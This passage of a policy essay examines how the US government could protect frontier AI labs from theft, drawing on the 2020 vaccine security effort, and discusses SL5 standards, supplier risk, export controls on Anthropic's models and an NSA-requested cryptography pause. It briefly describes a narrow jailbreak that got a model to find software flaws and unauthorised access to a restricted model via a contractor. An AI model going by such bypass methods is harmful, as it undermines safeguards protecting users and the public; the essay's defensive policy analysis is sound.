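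Little from the 2020 effort would help labs prevent distillation. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many questions someone can ask with the same login details, but a distiller can open thousands of accounts. The most relevant part of the 2020 effort was the sharing of technical indicators among rival vaccine makers. Labs could similarly share signs of a distillation campaign, which would help them close accounts sooner but wouldn't stop distillation.

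### The proposed sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, made a much more ambitious proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025. He called for a national programme lasting two to three years, in which the White House would coordinate the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies. He thought companies would spend too little on security without it. A lab bears only part of the harm if its model is stolen or sabotaged, and one that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that don't.

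The programme would cover five areas:

- **Software:** The NSA and CISA would give labs better methods for finding weaknesses in their code, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs.
- **Hardware:** Agencies would share technology that protects chips from tampering and map where the parts come from.
- **Staff:** CISA would help design faster background checks and tighter controls on access to the weights.
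- **Buildings:** The government would study a highly secure data centre, test a small one that runs models but does not train them, and then build full-sized ones.
- **Operations:** The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them. Intelligence agencies would also speed up clearances so that they could share secret warnings with key staff.

The vaccine effort, which Nevo does not mention, had counterparts to the supplier maps, background checks and secret warnings, but not to the data centres. In 2020 the agencies mostly tried to improve networks that companies already had. Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with the roughly $13 billion the government had committed to all of Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020.

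Nevo responds to concerns about cost by arguing that the country does not have to use everything at once. He wants it to develop the tools now, so that it can quickly protect a model at SL5 if the model turns out to be dangerous or strategically important. This seems sensible for technology that takes years to develop, but less convincing for the full-sized data centres, which are expensive even if they are never needed.

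Work on SL5 has started outside government. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, which aimed in May 2025 to make SL5 possible for American labs within three years. A year later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard describes what engineers should build, but someone still has to pay for it and test whether it works.

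### Which of a lab's suppliers matter most?

The supplier search could start much sooner. Josh Corman's group at CISA looked for companies whose products were scarce, hard to replace and essential to the vaccine makers. A lab, for example, could score each of its suppliers from 1 to 5 on each of these three criteria and multiply the scores.

That gives a reasonable ranking for disruption, but Corman was trying to prevent delays. A lab also has to prevent theft, so a second score is useful. It multiplies how directly a break-in at the supplier could lead to the model weights by how easy the break-in would be. All the numbers are invented.

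| Supplier | Disruption: scarce × hard to replace × essential | Theft: access to weights × ease of break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of AI chips | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Cloud host | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Server maker | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Small software supplier | 1 × 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Data contractor | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The chip maker ranks first for disruption because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a chip shortage would only delay the lab's next model, without giving anyone a copy of the current one.

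Small software suppliers rank first for theft. Labs use many free software packages, some maintained by only a handful of people, and an update to one of these may run on the machines that hold the weights. Ee and Kraprayoon describe how attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that many AI tools depend on, to steal login details from anyone who installed it. Corman's original tests would miss such suppliers because software is never scarce.

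The cloud host is the hardest to rank. A break-in there could be the worst of all because the host may hold the weights, but the big hosts have excellent security teams. If its score for ease of break-in were 4 instead of 1, it would tie with the software supplier at 20.

The server maker's score could also be too low. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that Chinese parts in American data centres could give spies a way in. Labs often have no other source for these parts. If the parts make a break-in twice as easy, the server maker's score doubles to 12 and it moves into second place.

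Intruders can gain access through contractors who never handle the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos model through an outside contractor's access in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. There is no sign that they copied the weights, but they could use a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

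The government should probably approach the small software suppliers first. They are the least able to protect themselves, as the small vaccine suppliers were, while large cloud hosts and chip makers can afford their own defences. The software suppliers would need different help, though, because scanning a volunteer's internet addresses doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the code. The volunteer would need experts to review the code and better protection for the account that publishes updates. Volunteers would also need persuading to accept help. Steve Luczynski of CISA's task force told The Verge that "everybody's concerned when the government's calling", and a programmer who works alone in another country might be especially concerned.

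### Is the vaccine effort a good model?

The best argument for copying the 2020 effort is that the government has information labs cannot get elsewhere. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the government's intelligence and cybersecurity expertise could help labs secure their systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that companies cannot protect their most advanced internal models alone. The vaccine effort showed that agencies can start giving this kind of help within months, without new laws or buildings.

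Getting started should also be easier with AI labs than it was with vaccine developers. Only a few labs are at the frontier, and they are well known, whereas CISA had to find hundreds of vaccine suppliers. Even partial protection would be useful, because a model is safer if criminals and weaker states cannot steal it, even if stronger states still can.

Arnold argues that AI labs should not be treated like drug companies, because they are closer to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He thinks their riskiest models need government-audited data centres and security-cleared staff. His contrast is a little unfair to the vaccine case, because he has in mind normal drug regulation, which is mostly about disclosure and safe products. In 2020 the government treated some drug companies as strategic assets. But he is right that a voluntary scheme leaves the most important decisions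 to the companies.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to improve security at AI labs. Voluntary cooperation with the government was among the easiest for companies to accept, but they gave it the lowest rating for the security it would achieve, because companies would take part unevenly and improve only in some areas. They still thought the government could help write standards, share intelligence, test labs' defences and vet staff.

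The vaccine record may also make this sort of help look more effective than it would be for AI. Most of the known attacks on vaccine research were simple, and there is no sign that a top intelligence agency seriously tried to stop production. A state might try much harder to steal an AI model if it thought the model would give it a military advantage, and it would need only one successful theft.

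These objections are good reasons to add other defences to the 2020 services, but not to delay those services. The NSA could start checking a lab's domains against its intelligence within days. A data centre that meets SL5 would take years to build, and labs will keep training models that other countries want during that time.

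## What happens when the protector is also the customer and the regulator?

In 2020 vaccine companies accepted help from CISA partly because Josh Corman could tell them that it was neither their regulator nor the police. Other parts of the government were paying for research and had agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses, and the FDA would decide whether anyone could use them. Because protecting, buying and regulating were mostly the jobs of different agencies, a company could ask CISA about a suspicious login without telling the officials who would judge its vaccine.

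The roles were not fully separate even then. The FBI investigates crimes, and HHS, the FDA's parent department, supplied some members of the Security and Assurance team. The roles overlap much more for AI labs.

| Role | Vaccine makers in 2020 | AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | HHS and the Defense Department | The Defense Department, among others |
| Security adviser | CISA, the FBI and the NSA | The NSA, CISA and the FBI |
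| Judge of the product | The FDA | The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre |
| Power to stop the product | The FDA | The Commerce Department, through export controls |

A lab that calls the NSA about a hacker is talking to an agency that may also influence when the lab can release its next model.

### Why a company might hide a break-in

Corman worried about hospitals that could face a privacy fine after a ransomware attack. Any company that expects a penalty has a similar reason not to report a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab finds hackers in its network. Government help would save it $4 million, but reporting the break-in would bring a $10 million penalty. If the lab doesn't report it, there is a 20 percent chance that officials will find out anyway and impose a $25 million penalty.

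Reporting costs the lab 10 − 4 = $6 million. Silence costs it 0.2 × 25 = $5 million on average, so a lab that cares only about money will say nothing.

The government could raise the penalty for not reporting a break-in, but the penalty would have to exceed $30 million before reporting became cheaper for the lab, or $120 million if the chance of discovery were only 5 percent. Heavy penalties therefore work badly when officials are unlikely to notice a break-in, and in 2020 they took months to notice Russian spies in their own networks. If the government instead promised not to penalize a lab for what it reported, the lab would be $4 million better off reporting.

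Many companies would eventually report a serious break-in, but only after their lawyers had worked out the possible consequences for the company. If a lab limits its outgoing traffic so that copying the model weights takes 18 days, two weeks of legal discussion could use up most of the time available to stop the theft.

A penalty that delays a new model by a month could cost a lab far more than a fine, and the lab cannot easily estimate that risk if the rules are secret.

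### Early access under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up the government's voluntary system for testing new models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The system has five steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
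3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) instead described the 30 days as coming before public release.

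On paper, labs can refuse. The order bars officials from using this section to create compulsory licensing and requires them to protect the confidentiality of the models they see. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight, short of formal licensing. A Lawfare article co-written by Frazier, who had earlier called for a similar testing period, found the section "conspicuously hands-off".

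### The order against Anthropic

Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, to stop Anthropic from offering two new models. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

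The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared people could get round the models' safeguards. Officials had also heard warnings from Anthropic itself. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

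Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The company also said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch.

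Anthropic's account is more detailed, but it is hard to check because the government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. A jailbreak that finds minor flaws in a demonstration might find serious ones elsewhere, and officials may have had other evidence. Still, Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent all narrow jailbreaks. If that is right, and any one of them were enough to withdraw a model, hardly any model could stay on sale.

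On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 began to return the next day. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked hard to protect both security and America's lead in AI. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

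Masnick wrote in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about the jailbreak. If so, Amazon did what a good warning system should encourage, and Anthropic lost its two best models within days. The next company to find a weakness in a partner's model may wait before telling the government.

### Licensing in practice

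Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. The company told O'Brien that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argued that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. A lab can legally refuse to join the voluntary framework, but it now knows that the government can take its models off the market.

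Conner accepted that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected that one president could decide such cases in secret. An administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's committee. It could also delay one company's model and approve a competitor's. He wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the president. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a transparent legal process.

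In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The framework was still secret, so it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

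Some writers on the right agree with the diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a "de facto involuntary" licensing scheme. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration that controls a lab's access to revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with limits on speech. The commitments Anthropic made before the controls ended were concessions of this sort, though they may well have been sensible.

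"Licensing in practice" fairly describes June and early July, when one lab needed permission to bring back its models and another waited for approval before a full launch. It is harder to tell how strict the system has been since. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework.

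The government's role as a customer adds to the problem. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, following a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. The department wants to label the company a "supply chain risk". A lab in that position might reasonably wonder whether the government would use its report of a break-in as evidence that it is a risky supplier.

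### The pause in code-breaking research

On 6 December 2026, Axios co-founder VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government's role was larger than the public knew. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. The labs had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

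The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A pause is a crude form of protection, because it leaves hackers no new results to steal.

VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and sometimes delays their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name his sources or the models, which may include the already public cases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. He called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking".

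Other evidence supports the central part of his account. The NSA said on 2 December that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). VandeHei was unsure whether every lab had paused, but a Reuters story on 3 December, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said all three had.

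Those sources said the NSA was considering much tighter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see important code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA's conflict of interest goes beyond its dealings with the labs. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and keeping a weakness secret can help it break those codes while leaving American companies exposed. In this case it warned the public sooner than the labs expected, which is some evidence that it put defence first, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it would always do so.

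Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority over code-breaking. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

How much a pause matters depends on how far behind those foreign companies are. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that gap applies to cryptography and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of the lead. If the lead was instead the seven or eight months that Rosen and Covino estimated in spring, the pause would have used up about a quarter of it.

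The episode is also the best sign that the labs still trust the NSA. They shared important discoveries with it in the same year that the government forced one of them to withdraw its models. But a discovery is easier to report than a break-in, because it makes the lab look clever rather than careless. The pause has also frustrated researchers at the labs, according to Reuters, and they may be slower to speak up next time.

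### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

David Feith's 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee contains the most developed proposal for combining government protection with duties for companies. Feith argued that a start-up can become important to foreign spies within months, for example because its prototype suddenly works or the army starts to depend on its product. He says such a company has crossed a "counterintelligence threshold", whether or not it has a government contract, and he wants the intelligence agencies to look for these companies systematically and offer them help.

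What a company receives, and what it owes in return, would depend on its position:

| Company | What the government would provide | What the company would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Any company that crosses the threshold | Threat intelligence, a named contact, security assessments, advice on insiders and foreign investors | Nothing compulsory |
| A company with classified information or sensitive contracts | Access to that information or work | Stronger security obligations |
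| A frontier AI lab | Classified warnings, help with vetting and investigations, quick coordination after incidents | Serious standards for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response |

Feith calls the arrangement for labs a "security compact". It would deal with hackers, insiders and distillation, and he wants it to last, unlike the emergency effort of 2020. It resembles Moderna's contract, in which the company accepted security duties in exchange for government money, except that a lab would receive information it cannot buy.

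Feith does not say how officials would measure the threshold, who would check that a lab met the standards, or what would happen if it did not. If the NSA both warned a lab about threats and inspected it, the lab would have a reason to hide problems from the agency advising it.

He also wants any federal framework for frontier AI to include counterintelligence. This would be efficient, since the same experts could study a model and the network that holds it. But it would tie protection to decisions about releasing models, and Corman's promise to vaccine companies depended on keeping the two apart.

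### Access to private networks

A lab's network holds model weights and also what customers have typed into the models, which can include medical questions, legal documents and unpublished research. Anthropic said in June that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. An agency that monitored such a network for hackers might also see private conversations. The NSA is a spy agency, and DiMolfetta reports that it wants access to "all" AI models.

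Much of the most useful help needs no such access. The NSA could run checks like Overwatch's without touching the lab's network. For anything more intrusive, the lab and the agency could agree in writing on what officials may look at, how long they may keep it and whom they may tell. General McCurry's lawyer served a similar purpose by sitting in on meetings with vaccine companies. Feith's security assessments would also be voluntary.

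Making help voluntary is a weaker safeguard if the government can punish a lab in other ways for refusing it. A lab waiting for approval of a new model may not feel free to turn down an NSA assessment of its network.

### Large companies and public money

Government protection could also help the biggest labs against their competitors. A lab with a direct line to the NSA can use it to advertise its security to banks and governments, an advantage smaller rivals lack. The choice of "trusted partners" can likewise favor large customers over small ones. Representative Andy Ogles said that about 50 large companies had received early access to the most advanced model to fix flaws in their software, while smaller companies had to wait (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

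Security standards can have the same effect. If meeting them costs $50 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. Feith partly avoids this by offering start-ups help before asking anything of them. The government could also publish its criteria for protection and early access, so that companies it turned down could challenge the decision.

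Taxpayers might object to guarding some of the richest companies in the world. In 2020 they got vaccines in return, but the profits from a more secure AI model go mainly to the lab. Feith himself points to hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI, and investors with that much money can afford better security.

The best reply is that a stolen model could harm people who have no connection with the lab. The lab has too little reason to pay for protection against that harm, as Sella Nevo argued, so some public spending is justified. It makes sense for the government to give labs secret warnings for free, since they cost little to pass on once the intelligence has been collected. Labs should pay for ordinary security themselves. Highly secure data centres are the difficult case because they are expensive, but the government could pay part of the cost in return for some of the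 computing power, much as it paid vaccine makers and received doses.

### Foreign staff and users

The order against Anthropic showed how quickly national security rules can affect foreign staff. It barred some of Anthropic's employees from using models they may have helped build. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. Labs employ foreign experts all over the world, and under such rules would have to seek exemptions or leave important research to Americans.

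Foreign staff do create some risk. Feith cites Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while quietly setting up his own business in China. A jury convicted him in January. But Feith wants labs to look at conduct, undisclosed affiliations, unusual activity and who has access to the most sensitive systems, rather than exclude foreigners. These checks would catch an American who sells secrets for money, whom a nationality rule would miss, and let a lab keep most of its foreign experts.

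Foreign customers have different worries. A company in Germany may not want to give its documents to a lab that works closely with US intelligence agencies, and it has now seen that the US government can cut off its access in one evening. A published agreement that kept the agencies away from customer data would help with the first concern, but only limits on the use of export controls would help with the second.

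Export rules can also get in the way of defence. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association, told the House hearing that leading labs already had separate agreements to share information with government agencies. He asked for clearer guidance on export controls and competition law, presumably because a lab's lawyers might otherwise stop it from warning a rival or a foreign engineer.

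### Separating advisers from regulators

The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to separate the protector from the customer and the regulator again, as in 2020. A lab would report break-ins to a team that could not pass the details to officials who test models, impose export controls or award contracts. The 2015 information-sharing act already bars agencies from using shared threat indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, but it is unclear whether that protection would cover information about a jailbreak.

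Aviation has a working example. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally does not punish unintentional violations reported this way, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to admit their mistakes, and the regulator still learns what is going wrong.

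The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few labs. When NASA describes a mistake by an unnamed pilot, the pilot could be any of thousands of people, but officials who hear that an unnamed lab with a powerful new cybersecurity model has lost some files can probably guess which lab it is.

Expertise is also scarce. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly, and CISA lost experts in its 2025 staff cuts. If the NSA has to both test models and protect labs, separate teams could do the work, but both would report to the director who decides which models the government should test. A lab might trust CISA more but get better help from the NSA.

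Complete separation would be dangerous in some cases. If the adviser learned that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a model that could attack power stations, other officials would need to know immediately to warn the power companies. The government could publish a list of such exceptions, so that a lab would know before asking for help which facts its adviser would have to pass on.
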